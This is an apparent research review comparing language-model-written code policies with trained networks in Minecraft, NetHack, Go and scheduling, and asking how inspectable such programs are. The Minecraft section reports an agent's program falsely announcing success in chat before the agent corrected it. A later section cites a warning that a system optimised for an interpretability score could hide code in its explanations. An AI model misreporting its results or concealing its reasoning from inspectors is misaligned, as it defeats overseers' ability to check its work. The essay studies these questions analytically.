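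Two hobby projects had also recently reported killing the dragon. One gave 37 high-level Minecraft tools to a single Claude Opus 5 agent, and the other used a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty. The DeepMind agents had less help because they wrote everything above the standard library themselves.

### Networks that play from the screen

Trained policies have not come close to reaching the dragon, but most of them played a harder version of the game, in which they had to interpret the screen and choose key presses and mouse movements many times a second.

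In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate the play in about 70,000 hours of online videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so a second network, trained on about 2,000 hours of play with recorded actions, predicted them. They then improved the first network with reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute games. It found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of its games, compared with 15 per cent for human players with the same goal. A network trained by reinforcement learning from random weights did not even learn to collect wood reliably, since a player has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get one log.

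DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report that every copy they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. However, their version of the game made it easier to break blocks and craft items.

Later work has tried to train agents from recordings alone, because practice by a half-trained agent can be slow or unsafe outside games. Dreamer 4, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way. Mirror, the system presented in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), raised the success rate from 0.7 to 5.5 per cent. One of its networks generates a short video of what should happen next, and another chooses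 the actions that would make it happen.

| System | Information | Actions | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining | Screen | Mouse and keyboard | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of 10-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | Screen, plus inventory, equipped item, health, hunger and breath | Simplified controls | Diamond found by every trained copy |
| Dreamer 4 | Screen | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in 0.7% of 60-minute games |
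| Mirror, trained on recordings | Screen, plus inventory and health for choosing subgoals | Mouse and keyboard | Diamonds in 5.5% of 60-minute games |
| Voyager | Game data as text | Programs using Mineflayer | Diamond tool in one of three runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon team | Game data as text | Programs using Mineflayer | Dragon killed in the only run |

Wang and colleagues chose not to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen, because Mineflayer handles seeing and moving for Voyager. These results therefore don't measure the performance gap between code and deep RL.

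#### The same models with different controls

*LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language models with several sets of controls to measure how much the controls affect their scores. On eight stages of the main quest, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30 out of 100 when it had to use screenshots, mouse and keyboard while the game kept running. It scored 51 with basic tools, which describe the surroundings in text and carry out simple actions such as mining a block. It scored 99 with high-level tools that automate whole activities, including fighting the dragon.

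None of the four models tested could complete any of the benchmark's 29 main tasks from the screen in real time. A model started empty-handed and killed the dragon in only one run. In that run, Opus 5.5 had the high-level tools, and the game paused while the model was thinking.

Mineflayer and its route planner seem to offer more help than the basic tools and less than the high-level ones. Xie and colleagues did not test Gemini 4 Argon, but their results suggest that it would have done much worse if it had played from the screen. The interface probably explains a large part of the Gemini team's lead over the trained networks.

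### Where the decision rule is

A fixed code policy contains the rule for every action the agent will take. In the Gemini run, the median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and then the agent had to write another. Its choice of actions therefore had two steps:

program = M(history)

action = program(observation)

Here M is the language model, and the history includes earlier results, chat messages and notes. A person can read the program, but M is a very large neural network.

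The fight with the dragon shows how much depends on M. For the first several hours, the players attacked the dragon, died, wrote down lessons and tried again. About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It also worked out that players without a pickaxe could stack dirt beside a pillar to climb it, punch the crystal, then dig back down. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one.

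A program for climbing a dirt pillar is easy to understand, and an inspector who had read every program from the first 20 hours would have learned how the players moved, fought and crafted. But the inspector could not have predicted when the players would change their plan or what the new plan would be, because the language model made those decisions.

Knowing what the model had learned would not have settled the matter either. Gemini 4 Argon had probably learned from its training data that the crystals heal the dragon, since this is common knowledge among players. The team still spent hours on the fight before auratian's suggestion changed its approach. Even though janesick and auratian were copies of the same model, they proposed different plans at the start.

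The policy is better understood as the whole system, including the language model and its memory, than as the collection of 2,783 programs, so it isn't a code policy in the strict sense. The collection has no rule for choosing among the programs, and many would be useless in another world. The program that located the stronghold, for instance, only had to work once and contains the coordinates of janesick's first throw as fixed numbers.

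Mirror reverses the Gemini team's division of work. A hand-written rule picks the next subgoal, such as making a stone pickaxe, based on the player's inventory, health and open menus, and neural networks carry it out. An inspector could predict the order of Mirror's subgoals from the rule but not its movements, whereas the movements within a program are the predictable part of the Gemini team's system.

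### What a log of programs can predict

A log of programs is still a much better record than a log of raw actions. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a log of the keys four players held over 27 hours would have about 7.8 million entries. The 2,783 programs are shorter and contain conditions and comments. A raw log of the search for the stronghold would show a player throwing an object twice, while the program shows that janesick was calculating where two lines cross. The program also shows what would have happened in a situation that never arose, because it includes an instruction to stop recording after 4.5 seconds if no eye appeared.

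Inspectors can also use the log to explain mistakes. At one point, auratian's program falsely announced a success in the chat. Two minutes later, auratian corrected the message and blamed "an unguarded script branch", meaning that the program sent the announcement without first checking the result. An inspector could not tell from the message alone whether this was a bug or a deliberate lie, but could check by reading the code. Someone who read the code before it ran could have predicted the false announcement.

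Some of the agents' habits are predictable over longer periods. The agents kept 42 helper functions available between programs. A fix for a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function appears in 655 programs across all four agents, and 1,519 programs refer to a counter that stops leftover code from earlier programs. An inspector who saw these functions spread through the log could reasonably expect them in the next program.

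But an inspector can't tell from the log what the next program will be for. Each player had a program running only about 40 per cent of the time, and during the rest its next move usually depended on code that did not exist yet. Even from a finished program, an inspector can learn what the player will attempt but not whether it will succeed, because that depends on monsters, terrain and the other players.

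The programs also do not always show why an agent acted. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four players deliberately jumped to their deaths within six minutes. According to the team's notes, the dragon had become stuck and would reset only if everyone left its dimension. Dying was a quick way out, because dead players return to their beds in the ordinary world. Without that explanation, a program that walks a player over an edge looks like a serious bug. An inspector would need the notes and chat as well as the code to understand the jumps, and the agents were free to change their plans at any time.

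## What limits code policies as tasks grow

The Minecraft agents got through a 27-hour task because a language model kept deciding what to do next. A fixed code policy doesn't have that help. Whether it can handle a larger task depends partly on how the task has grown. A larger task may give the agent a camera image instead of a list of positions, last longer, have more rules, hide information the agent must work out from earlier events, or require more precise movements.

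A program can fail at a larger task for two reasons. There may be no reasonably short program that does the job, which is a limit on *expression*. Or a suitable program may exist, but the language model can't find it or keep it working as it grows, which is a limit on *authorship*. Length matters because a program of unlimited length could copy any network. For example, someone could type the roughly 720,000 weights of Verma and colleagues' racing network into a Python file, but it would be the same network in a different format.

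Better language models can overcome limits on authorship but not limits on expression, so whether code policies can scale depends on which kind of limit a task reaches. The table shows which limit is more likely for each kind of task growth.

| How the task grows | Example | Likelier limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw perception | From object positions to a camera image | Expression |
| Longer horizon | From a rally in Pong to a whole quest | Authorship |
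| More rules | From Breakout to a game with hundreds of monsters and objects | Authorship |
| Longer histories | From a visible board to hidden cards | Probably authorship |
| Finer control | From four buttons to eight joint torques | Mostly authorship |

### Long routes and short programs

A long task does not always need a long program. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) prove this in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* for a family of problems called gridworlds, where an agent crosses a flat, square map divided into straight-sided regions. Each region allows movement only in certain directions, such as right and down. The agent has to reach a target region in as few moves as possible, and each move is one straight line within a region.

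Their programs consist of loops. Each loop repeats a few rules until the agent reaches a particular edge, and each rule sends an agent on one line towards another. In one example, the agent has to spiral inwards to a small target in the middle of the map. It goes round six times in 25 moves, but the program needs only one loop with four rules. A tighter spiral would take more moves with the same four rules.

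Shabadi and colleagues prove that an optimal program of this kind exists whenever there is a route to the target, and that its size is at most polynomial in the number of regions. Doubling the number of regions therefore multiplies the maximum size by a roughly constant factor, such as 4 or 8, however long the route is. Weng's program for Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, stores a memorised route and gets longer with every action because it has no landmarks to navigate by.

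The proof applies only if the program's author has an exact map, the agent always knows where it is, every move works as planned, and nothing else moves. The map must also be flat. In three dimensions, no algorithm can determine for every map whether a route exists, so an author could search forever without learning whether there is one. This can prevent the author from writing the program even if the program itself would be short.

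### Recognising images without a network

The gridworld programs receive exact coordinates, whereas a program with a camera has to find the objects first. Colour was enough to find the ball in Breakout. People can recognise a dog but can't write down how they do it, and networks learn to do it from very large numbers of examples. Decades of work on computer vision have not produced a compact program that picks out dogs from the pixels of ordinary photographs, in every pose and light, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

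In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng writes that he can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet with pure Python code and no neural network. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers usually divide into 1,000 categories. One developer has since used Claude Code and Codex to build a vision system without a neural network for ten of them. Even a high score on those ten would leave most of the problem unsolved, since random guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time with ten categories and 0.1 per cent with a thousand.

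One approach halfway between code and an ordinary deep network is to build a classifier from many small networks whose roles people can describe. A participant in the online discussion of *Constructability*, an essay about building AI from understandable parts, reported that such a classifier was 79 per cent accurate at deciding whether a picture belonged to a particular category. An ordinary deep network reached 92 per cent, and guessing would have given 50. The approach therefore lost 13 percentage points on a simple yes-or-no question, even though its parts were still networks.

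ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks for coding agents, includes a perception task that bans deep learning. The agents have 12 hours to write software that finds the text, tables, formulas and figures on PDF pages with older computer-vision tools. Their scores ranged from 9.5 to 36.9 out of 100. GPT-5.5 beat the older GPT-5.4 by nine points on average across all the tasks, but scored seven points lower on this one (29.8 against 36.9). The limit here may therefore be what code can express without deep learning, rather than how well the model writes it. But this is only one task, GPT-5.4 completed fewer than three valid runs of it, and the benchmark gives no neural network score for comparison.

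Robot systems such as CaP-Agent0 avoid the problem by leaving perception to a network, at the cost of a part that nobody can read.

### Hidden cards and exact forces

When an agent has to remember and interpret a long history, the principle is easy to write down. In Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, Bayes' rule tells a player how to revise a belief after a hint:

P(my cards | hint) ∝ P(hint | my cards) × P(my cards)

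The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The hard part is calculating P(hint | my cards), the chance that the partner would have given this hint if the player held those cards. The program needs a model of how the partner thinks, including what the partner expects the player to understand. It also has to consider many possible hands. In a two-player game, a hand has five cards, each of one of 25 kinds, so there are up to 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, combinations before the player rules any out.

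Chirra and colleagues suggested that rules for tracking such beliefs are merely hard to write. If so, the limit is the difficulty of writing the code rather than what code can express. No experiment has yet distinguished between these two limits. Even if a compact program exists, it might take too long to run.

How well code policies handle fine control seems to depend mostly on how well language models write them. Short formulas beat neural networks in several of the flow-control tasks, and a numerical search can find the constants that language models choose badly. The Ant robot may be an exception, because Weng's program needed a planner to reach its best scores. This could be because no simple gait is good enough, or because Codex stopped looking too soon.

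### Coupling complexity

As a game gains rules, the programs that play it gain special cases that interfere with each other. Weng calls this difficulty *coupling complexity* and defines it as the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past constraints that an author has to consider at once when making a change.

The number of lines in a policy is a poor guide to how hard it is to maintain. Weng contrasts a 500-line policy that has clearly separated parts, good tests and useful logs with an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other. The longer one may be easier to maintain. For example, a programmer can change how it tracks the ball without considering the code that moves the paddle, as long as the tracker still reports a position in the same form.

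He thinks this difficulty held back *expert systems*, the large collections of hand-written rules that were once a leading approach to AI. A programmer would add a rule to fix one case, break another, and add an exception for that one, until nobody dared to delete anything. In his view, many such rules were good enough but took people too much work to maintain, and coding agents have made maintenance easy.

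Weng offers several working hypotheses about how much coupling complexity an agent can handle:

- Clearer feedback lets the same model maintain a more complex program.
- With the same tools and feedback, a stronger model can maintain a more complex program.
- Separate modules, tests and recorded replays reduce how much the model has to keep in mind.
- Memory and tools have much the same effect as a longer context, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.
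- A program that only grows, and that nobody ever simplifies, will eventually exceed what any given agent can maintain.

*EdgeBench* gives some support to the hypothesis about memory. Over 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 on 17 tasks when it kept its files and history throughout, but 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and only the best counted. On 42 tasks, a version with a context of a million tokens (word fragments) scored 4.4 points more than one with 200,000, although both could keep notes in files. These are mostly ordinary programming tasks rather than code policies, but keeping a growing program in order is similar work in both.

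*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that supports the idea about tests. Language models played games, then revised a collection of programs and notes that fresh copies of the same model would use in later games. Each revision had to be well formed and its code had to run, but nobody checked whether it improved play. On a five-by-five Go board, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last revision, when an error in one of its tools made its score drop sharply. Opus 4.8 won 40 per cent of its test games before any revisions and between 10 and 25 per cent near the end, though with only 20 test games at a time, some of that decline may be chance. Weng's Codex, by contrast, had to confirm after every simplification that the score had held up.

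None of this measures coupling complexity, which has no unit. Weng's hypotheses would be more useful if someone could calculate a program's complexity in advance and predict when an agent would start to break the program.

### Why hand-written bots won at NetHack

NetHack is a good historical test because hand-written programs and trained neural networks entered the same competition. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon of around 50 levels to retrieve an amulet, then wins by *ascending*. The game has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies has to start again in a new dungeon. The screen consists of text characters, so perception is easy, and the difficulty comes from the game's length and rules.

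*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track, which used a network for fighting and ordinary code for almost everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a gap of more than fourfold, probably because it compares AutoAscend with purely neural agents.

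AutoAscend's authors divided the game into *strategies*, such as exploring a level, fighting or emergency healing. A more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one, so the program stops exploring when a monster appears and stops fighting when its health runs low. In a fight, it scores 34 possible actions and takes the best. Three rules for food brought a significant improvement:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
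2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
3. If fainting from hunger, pray, but wait at least 500 turns between prayers.

An author can copy the third rule from a player's guide. A network that learns by trial and error has to survive long enough to starve, happen to pray at the right moment, and then connect the prayer with points that arrive much later. Hambro and colleagues cite this kind of problem as a main reason for the result. Programmers could write whole strategies and use published knowledge of the game, but there was no good way to give that knowledge to a network. The programs also kept an explicit record of levels they had left and items they had seen.

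The interface may have added to the networks' difficulties. The ICLR blog post *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that a learned agent could use the game's menus properly once it had extra observations and actions for them. Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on a large set of AutoAscend's games and improved on earlier neural agents' median scores by 25 to 127 per cent. Their agents still fell short of the best programs, and a larger network was not enough to close the gap.

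So in 2021, code handled a long game with many rules better than deep RL did, but still not well. The median score of 5,300 is only a little above a beginner's, and winning human games average 6.98 million points. The programs were also "many thousands of lines" long. An earlier bot, BotHack, had won the game, but *LuckyMera* (2023) attributes this mostly to an exploit that worked in an old version but no longer does.

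### NetHack in 2026

On 21 September 2026, the language model GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns, using helper programs it had written itself (Kenny 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). It played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, and could consult anything, including the game's source code. In November, *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson 2026) reported that the software-testing company Antithesis had also won the game.

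Astra's win is more like the Minecraft run than AutoAscend, because its helper programs did the tedious work while the language model kept making the decisions. Singh and colleagues tested a similar arrangement over 41 rounds of ten games each. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its mean score from about 2,000 to about 6,000 by revising its tools and notes between rounds, while five other models showed no reliable improvement. These scores can't be compared with AutoAscend's 5,300, because all the games in this test used a Valkyrie, while the 2021 competition used all the characters.

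*EdgeBench* comes closer to a test of fixed code policies. Its agents have 12 hours to write a complete decision policy for NetHack, which then has to survive in several newly generated dungeons. Opus 4.8's policies averaged 41.9 out of 100, those of three other models averaged between 20 and 23, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's averaged 3.3. The strength of the model writing the policy clearly matters. In Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a similar game, no model averaged more than 13.4. The benchmark doesn't include AutoAscend or a trained network, so we can't tell from these scores whether the 2021 result still holds.

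*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed collection of code can help language models play NetHack yet still leave them far from finishing it. The collection had 78 Python skills, for jobs such as exploring, fighting and leaving a shop, and 14 models chose among them. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 per cent of games with the skills, but in only 3 per cent when it had to choose every keystroke itself. Averaged over all the models, though, the skills raised progress through the game only from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent.

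One NetHack study argues that no practical library of skills can cover every situation in the game. When the researchers removed some of the skills, performance generally dropped less for agents that could also press individual keys than for agents that had only the remaining skills. A fixed code policy has no language model to improvise with key presses when no skill fits, so its author has to foresee those situations or write general rules that cover them.

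### Games where networks lead

In Go, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and simulated racing, no program without a neural network is publicly known to have come close to the best learned agents. Go illustrates a possible reason. A chess program can usefully estimate who is winning by adding up the values of the pieces, and programs that combined such formulas with fast search beat the best human players long before they used neural networks. In Go, a stone's value depends on groups of stones all over the board, and no one found a formula that captured it well enough.

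The closest recent evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' five-by-five version of Go. Claude Fable 5 improved its tools until it won 80 per cent of games against middle settings of GNU Go, a traditional Go program, and half against a higher setting. But this board has 25 points, compared with 361 on a full board, and the language model was still choosing the moves.

Zhang and colleagues' readable StarCraft program controls units in combat, but a full match also involves scouting, building an economy and planning against a hidden opponent. Verma and colleagues' racing program was slower than the network it imitated, but it came from a simple search in 2018. No one has published an attempt by the coding agents of 2026 at any of these four games in full, and some of them might do much better than the older programs, so the lack of rival programs is weaker evidence than it looks.

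A test in Slay the Spire, a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower full of monsters, would take fewer resources. In *Amber Eye*, the developer 8e9f trained a network from almost no knowledge of the game, using about 13.8 million games over a month on a desktop computer. It won 90 of 100 games at the highest difficulty, searching 262,000 positions per move. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that language models that choose moves directly win at most 20 per cent of games at that difficulty. A coding agent could write a program that uses the same search as 8e9f's but judges positions with a hand-written rule. The game needs no image recognition, so if this program still did much worse than the network, the cause would have to be the rules, the horizon or the judgement of positions.

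### The case for continued scaling

If code policies are limited mostly by how well language models write them, they should improve as the models do. *EdgeBench* measured how much agents improved in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally good. Between September 2025 and April 2026, this improvement grew roughly eightfold, and the overall trend was a doubling every three months.

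Giving the same model more time helps much less. Averaged over many tasks, the best score so far follows a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time to reach half of S_max, and β sets how abruptly the score rises. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve. The same pattern appeared in the student-competition games, where using a better agent helped more than tripling the practice. So code policies will probably scale through better models writing them rather than longer editing by the same model.

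### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, work best in the long run. He wrote that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a general method with more computing power overtakes those systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

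AutoAscend's rules about corpses and prayers are the kind of knowledge he meant. On this view, hand-written programs won in 2021 only because learning had not yet had enough computation. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) offers some support. Cornelisse used ordinary PPO to train a network from scratch on Craftax, another game of dungeons, crafting and monsters, and after 20 billion steps the network earned 71 per cent of the maximum return. The evidence from NetHack itself is less favourable, because Piterbarg and colleagues found that larger networks did not close the gap.

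The reply is that a language model is itself a product of the general methods Sutton favors. It learned to program using enormous amounts of data and computation, and it improves a policy by searching for changes that raise the score, so no person has to add the rules. A stronger model given the same instructions should write a better program.

Kenny's experience fits this. In January 2026, he believed that a language model would need a carefully hand-made set of tools to win at NetHack. Astra wrote its own tools, and Kenny did not read the code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry whose agent writes code as it plays unfamiliar puzzle games. Its makers found that hand-made tools hurt the agent and that it did better when it could improvise. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a similar case in robotics. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not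 complete any of a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. By May 2026, the general-purpose Opus 4.7 had completed all but one of them by itself in under ten minutes.

The reply holds for the model that writes the program, but not necessarily for the program itself. These examples show that general models are getting better at writing software and controlling machines, and in the two games the model kept control throughout. A finished program without a neural network still has to express its knowledge as rules that someone can write down. The best software that a general method produces may also contain a network. Weng, and Garnier and colleagues in their fluid problems, had to tell their coding agents not to train one.

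### Observations that would decide the question

A useful experiment would drop that ban and give coding agents tasks of increasing size, a fixed computing budget and permission to use any method. If the agents kept choosing plain programs as the tasks grew, and those programs matched the best trained networks, the bitter lesson would not count against code policies. If they switched to training networks beyond a certain size, developers with no special interest in readable code would presumably do the same.

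Another experiment would keep the ban but change which language model writes the policies. Successive models could write fixed policies for the same series of tasks, with deep RL agents trained on each task for comparison. Suppose one model's programs keep up with the deep RL agents until a game has 50 kinds of monster, and the next model's until it has 200. The limit would then be the models' ability to write policies, which would be improving. If several generations of models all fell behind at the same point, a limit on what fixed programs can express would be the more likely explanation.

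The two arguments differ most sharply over image recognition. If language models can overcome every obstacle by writing better code, one should eventually write a program that, without a neural network, recognises a hundred ImageNet categories about as well as a network does, and later all thousand. Such a program would remove the strongest example of a limit on what code can express. If each new generation of models still can't write one, while improving at everything else, code policies will have to rely on networks for vision.

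## Whether a larger program can still be inspected

As tasks get harder, language models will probably write longer policies. AutoAscend, the hand-written bot that won the 2021 NetHack competition, already had many thousands of lines. For a program that long to be inspectable, a person with suitable tools must still be able to read its decision rule and correctly predict what it will do in new situations. Length is only part of the problem, because some short programs are harder to predict than some long ones.

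### Four meanings of "readable"

People who call a program readable may mean any of four things:

- *Legible text:* someone who knows the programming language can say what each line does.
- *Simulation by hand:* a person can take a new observation and work out the program's action in a reasonable time.
- *Separable parts:* a person can understand one part without having to understand the rest.
- *Provable behaviour:* someone can prove a statement about what the program does for every possible input.

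Three programs from the earlier experiments have these properties in very different combinations.

| | Falling-film controller | Ant planner | Montezuma's Revenge route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation by hand | Yes, with a calculator | No | Yes |
| Separable parts | Partly | Partly | No |
| Provable behaviour | Limits on the jets | Limits on the torques | The exact button presses |

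#### Seven-digit constants

The falling-film controller of Garnier and colleagues combines four measurements of a wave, such as its slope and its hump, using constants like 0.5847514 and 0.9217264. Each measurement makes sense by itself, but all four come from the same row of sensor readings, so their effects overlap. Collecting the terms for a row of n readings gives the last reading a total weight of 1/n − 1.27, which is always negative. Extra liquid at the last sensor therefore pushes the jet's command in the opposite direction from extra liquid at any other sensor. A reader can't tell this from the names of the measurements and has to do the algebra to find it.

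Two constants in the turbulent-channel controller, 0.2109375 and 0.263671875, are exactly 0.5 × 0.75³ and 0.5 × 0.75³ × 1.25. They look like the result of repeatedly scaling a starting value of 0.5 up or down by a quarter, so their exact values may reflect the search more than the fluid. Garnier and colleagues removed parts of the controller one at a time to find out what each does. Without the step that rescales the flow readings on each wall, the score fell to 0.05 or less. Removing parts is a useful way to inspect a program, but it is a kind of testing and needs the fluid simulator.

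Some facts about the falling-film controller are easy to prove. Its commands stay between −1 and 1, and each step moves a jet 16 per cent of the way from its current setting to the new command. So a jet's setting cannot change by more than 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 in one step, whatever the sensors read. Proving that the film stays flat would be much harder, because the proof would also need equations for the liquid.

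#### A planner that needs a simulator

The Ant planner's code is clear, but nobody can work out its next action by hand. The action depends on 384 simulated steps of a four-legged robot, the unfinished part of the previous plan and random numbers, so knowing the robot's exact position is not enough to reproduce a decision.

A reader can still narrow down each action, because the code in *Learning Beyond Gradients* limits each correction that the planner adds to the gait. In one late version the limit was apparently 0.12, on a scale where full torque is 1, so a reader could use the gait's formula to predict every torque to within 0.12 without running a simulation. But small differences in torque add up over hundreds of steps, so the limit doesn't help much in predicting where the robot will be a minute later.

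#### A memorised route

The Montezuma's Revenge program is the easiest of the three to simulate. It plays back 86 stored sequences of button presses, so a reader can predict the thousandth press by looking it up. That prediction holds in any new situation, because the program always presses the same buttons.

An inspector can't predict what will happen to the player by reading a program that is a list of button presses. A jump to the left makes sense only if the earlier presses brought the player to the right ledge, so the inspector can't understand any sequence without the ones before it. The list also contains no reasons for the presses. An inspector who wants to know whether an agent is safe usually cares about the consequences of its actions, and has to run the program in the game to see them.

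### Measuring how well a program can be understood

Researchers often print a short program and call it interpretable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated such claims, probably because a study would need people who understand both programming and the task. They proposed a cheaper test with three copies of GPT-4:

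1. An *explainer* reads the program and describes it in ordinary language. It may mention numbers, but may not go line by line or use programming jargon.
2. A *verifier* checks the description for jargon and asks for another if it finds any.
3. A *reconstructor* reads only the description, together with the rules of the programming language, and tries to write the program again.

The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave. It is the best result from the reconstructor's five attempts.

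Bashir and colleagues first tried ten small C programs, for tasks such as sorting a list or calculating a square root. The reconstructor rebuilt every clear version correctly, scoring 1.0. The unclear versions were winning entries from a contest for deliberately baffling code, and the reconstructor scored 0.0 on them.

They then tested 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. They made the policies harder to understand by adding lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original and how often it got the same match result.

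| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| A different policy picked at random | 0.733 | 0.615 |

With 23 useless lines, the explanation did no better than another policy picked at random from the same set. Human-written Java policies were less affected, with their action score falling from 0.98 to 0.85 after the researchers added 71 lines.

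#### What the score misses

The score depends on what GPT-4 learned in training, and a human reader may know more or less. Its training data surely included many sorting programs, so it could rebuild one from a vague description. Adding useless lines is also only a stand-in for how programs grow, because the extra lines in a larger policy usually do something.

A high score can also hide a difference that matters in new situations. In one example from the paper, the original policy gives top priority to training workers, and the rebuilt one does not. The two still played identically, because early in the game the player can't afford or build anything else. On a map where the player started with a barracks, the rebuilt policy could spend its resources on soldiers first. Someone who relied on the explanation would then make a wrong prediction, even though the two policies had matched perfectly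 in the test.

Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard. They also warn against using the score as a training target, because a system could learn to hide the code in the explanation. Three years later, *Scheduling That Speaks* also left human studies to future work and used ChatGPT to explain one of its programs. This work therefore hasn't measured how often people correctly predict a program's actions in situations they haven't seen, which is central to the inspectability premise. In a simple experiment, researchers could give programmers policies of 50, 500 and 5,000 lines, ask them to predict each policy's actions in new situations, and record their answers and how long they took.

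### Keeping programs small on purpose

One way to keep a policy readable is to limit what its author can write. *Scheduling That Speaks* does this for job-shop scheduling, where each job needs time on several machines and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Its system, ProRL, writes programs that choose among five standard rules for picking the next job. One of its programs has only two conditions:

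- If 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, pick the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0, pick the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, pick the job with the shortest next operation.

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are ready to start. LD, JD and ST measure how unevenly work is spread across machines, jobs and single operations, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose LD and AM are 0.5, AO is 0.3, JD is 0.4 and ST is 0.9. The first sum is about −0.66 and the second is about 0.53, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. A person can do this calculation in a couple of minutes, but explaining why the weight on ST should be 1.84 is harder.

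#### The price of a depth limit

ProRL limits its programs to a depth of four, meaning at most four conditions between the start and a decision. The argument that deeper programs are stronger comes from a theorem. It says that the best program of depth d falls short of the best possible policy by at most

K × c^d

where K depends on the problem and c is a number between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5, each extra level halves the maximum shortfall, but it also roughly doubles the number of conditions the program can contain. A full program of depth four has 15 conditions with 90 fitted numbers, and one of depth eight has 255 conditions with 1,530. The proof assumes that every condition splits the situations it covers into two clearly smaller groups, and a real program may not manage that.

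ProRL's small programs produced shorter schedules on average than a network trained with PPO that chose from the same rules. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the programs' schedules were on average 9.1 per cent longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0 per cent for the network's. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the figures were 1.0 and 7.1 per cent.

Networks that build the schedule directly, without the menu, usually did better than ProRL. The best of them beat it on seven of the eight problem sizes in one standard collection, often by two or three percentage points. That gap is modest, and some factories might gladly accept it for a program that fits on an index card. But ProRL trains a separate program for each scheduling problem, so someone has to read a new program each time.

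#### One small language for 14 games

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* restricts the language its policies are written in. The policies, written for 14 games, can measure and compare distances and directions, and move or use an object. The only number they can contain is 2.5, though they can double or multiply it.

The restriction made an exhaustive search possible. An ordinary laptop tested about two million short programs per game in 20 minutes, starting with the shortest. The search also discarded clumsy expressions, such as a double "not", before they could become part of anything larger. On a scale where this search scores 1.00, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 by itself, even though it tried longer programs in every game. Codex scored 1.23 when it wrote the outline of a program and the search filled in the gaps.

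The language also made the programs weaker because they can't adjust a threshold or a delay to suit a particular game, which the researchers call their main limitation. PPO scored higher on average, mostly because it was far ahead in two games. But programs from the combined method beat PPO in ten of the 14 games, tied in one and lost in three when judged by the worst of several test runs. This measure favours the programs, since the search selected them by their worst run.

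Even these tiny programs could surprise the researchers. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. Under a one-line policy, the mouse circles the button until the map is full of cheese, and only then starts collecting. The researchers could explain this behavior once they had watched it.

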